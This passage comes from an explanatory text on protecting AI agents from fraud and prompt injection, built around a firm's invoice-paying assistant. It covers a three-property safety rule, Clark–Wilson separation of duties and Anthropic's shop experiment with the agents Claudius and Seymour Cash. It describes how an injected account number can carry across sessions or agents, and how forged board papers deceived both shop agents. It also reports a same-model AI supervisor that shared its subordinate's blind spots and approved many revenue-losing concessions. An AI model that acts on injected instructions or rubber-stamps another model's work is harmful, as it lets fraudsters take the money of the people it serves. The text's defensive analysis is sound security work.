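An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, either through a person's approval or some other reliable check. The firm's assistant has all three, so the firm would have to remove one or supervise the assistant.

| Property removed | What the assistant could still do | What could still go wrong |
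|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Pay approved invoices without opening the mail | Whoever enters the invoices may believe a false one |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Answer general enquiries from the public | A stranger may get it to send false or offensive replies |
| Changing things and communicating | Read the mail and prepare a list of payments for the clerk | The clerk may trust a list with the fraudster's account in it |

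Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta marking the combination in the second row as safe. An agent without private data can still do damage if a stranger's text can make it change things. Meta agreed and relabelled the combination as lower risk.

The rule also depends on what counts as one session. An assistant could read mail in the morning, save a note, and make payments in the afternoon without opening the mail. Each session would have only two of the properties, but if the note contains the fraudster's account number, the attack carries over into the second session. The same can happen when one agent reads the mail and another pays. Splitting the work only adds a step to the attack unless the software tracks where notes and messages came from.

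The rule's main attraction is its simplicity. A manager can apply it in an afternoon without writing policies for every tool, whereas provenance labels require somebody to label the data. But the rule is crude, because it treats a $5 payment like a $5 million one. Many useful assistants also need all three properties, and their safety then depends on how well they are supervised.

### Divided duties

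Accountants have long preferred that no single employee be able to complete a payment alone. David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, brought this practice into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military rules mostly governed who may read secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error.

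In their example, a company divides a purchase among four people. One authorises the order, a second records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment, which should happen only if the first three steps were done properly. If one person could do everything, he could order goods from a company that doesn't exist and pay for them. With the steps divided, the records should match reality unless several employees conspire.

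The Clark–Wilson model turns this into rules for a computer system. Employees can't edit important data directly. They can change it only through approved procedures, each of which leaves the records consistent, much as a bookkeeper enters every transaction in two accounts that must balance. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of

(user, procedure, data),

and whoever draws up the list has to divide the duties properly. A person who certifies a procedure may not also run it.

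Another of Clark and Wilson's rules covers information from outside, which they call unconstrained data. A procedure that accepts such data must either turn it into valid data or reject it, and somebody must have examined the procedure for that purpose. The account number in the $4,800 message is unconstrained data, and the firm would validate it through the callback to the supplier. This rule is less drastic than Biba's low-water mark, under which the assistant loses its power to pay as soon as it reads the message.

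The firm could divide the work like this:

| Who acts | Procedure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Enter an invoice | List of invoices awaiting approval |
| Warehouse employee | Confirm delivery | Delivery records |
| Clerk | Change bank details after a callback | Supplier file |
| Payment software | Pay if the invoice and delivery match | Company account |

The assistant can still believe the fraudster, but it can't change the supplier file. To get the money, the fraudster must also deceive the clerk or get her to skip the call. Narrow permissions alone would keep the assistant from changing the file. Dividing the duties also requires someone else to do the remaining work, using evidence the assistant didn't supply.

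How much this helps depends on whether the two parties make the same mistakes. If a fraudster can deceive the first with probability p, and can deceive the second with probability q once the first has been deceived, his chance of deceiving both is

p × q.

Suppose two checkers would each fall for a given lie 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail 1% of the time. If the second always believes what the first believes, both fail 10% of the time, so the second check adds no protection. Human colleagues are somewhere between these two cases, while two copies of one model could be close to the second.

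### A supervisor with the same weaknesses

Anthropic's shop provides a test of this. After the AI shopkeeper Claudius lost money on discounts and free items, Anthropic gave it a chief executive called Seymour Cash, another AI agent running on the same model. Cash set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash, the chief executive, refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, and the shop gave up all the revenue from both. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite Cash.

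Some of the lenient requests may have deserved approval, and Anthropic didn't publish how many did. Other changes happened around the same time, so the shop isn't a controlled experiment. Still, Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Neither agent saw a problem with the illegal onion contract until an employee mentioned the law. Cash also heard about customers largely from Claudius, so a customer who persuaded Claudius also shaped the request that reached Cash.

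By Clark and Wilson's standards, this was hardly a division of duties. Cash outranked Claudius but had no independent evidence to check, such as the delivery records a purchasing department would have. Someone later exploited this arrangement too, using forged board papers to deceive both agents.

Two other changes at the shop worked better. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, which led to more realistic offers. It also created an agent called Clothius to make custom clothing and other merchandise. Anthropic attributes part of Clothius's success to the clear separation between its job and Claudius's. Clothius had its own work and tools, whereas Cash mostly gave opinions about Claudius's work.

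A second copy of a model can still be useful if it has a narrow job. Guo and colleagues ran one version of their test with paid attackers in which another copy of the trained GPT-5-Mini checked each response against the ranking of instructions. The attackers succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 11.7% without this monitor. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in fifteen, so the evidence is only suggestive. When they trained an automated attacker against the model, it also made much slower progress with the monitor present. But on fixed attacks, such additions did little for the trained model and sometimes made it worse.

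The monitor had to decide whether a response broke a stated rule, which is a clearer question than whether a customer deserved a favour, the one Cash faced. Both agents also tended to be generous. For the $4,800 payment, the best second check would be a program that compares the account number with the supplier file, followed by a person who calls the supplier if the two differ. A model from another company might also make different mistakes from the first, though the same well-written email could still mislead it.

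Clark and Wilson knew that dividing duties fails when employees conspire. They suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that a dishonest employee can't count on getting a partner. Random selection doesn't give this protection when copies of one model perform the steps, because the copies share the same weaknesses and a fraudster can deceive them all without any of them conspiring.
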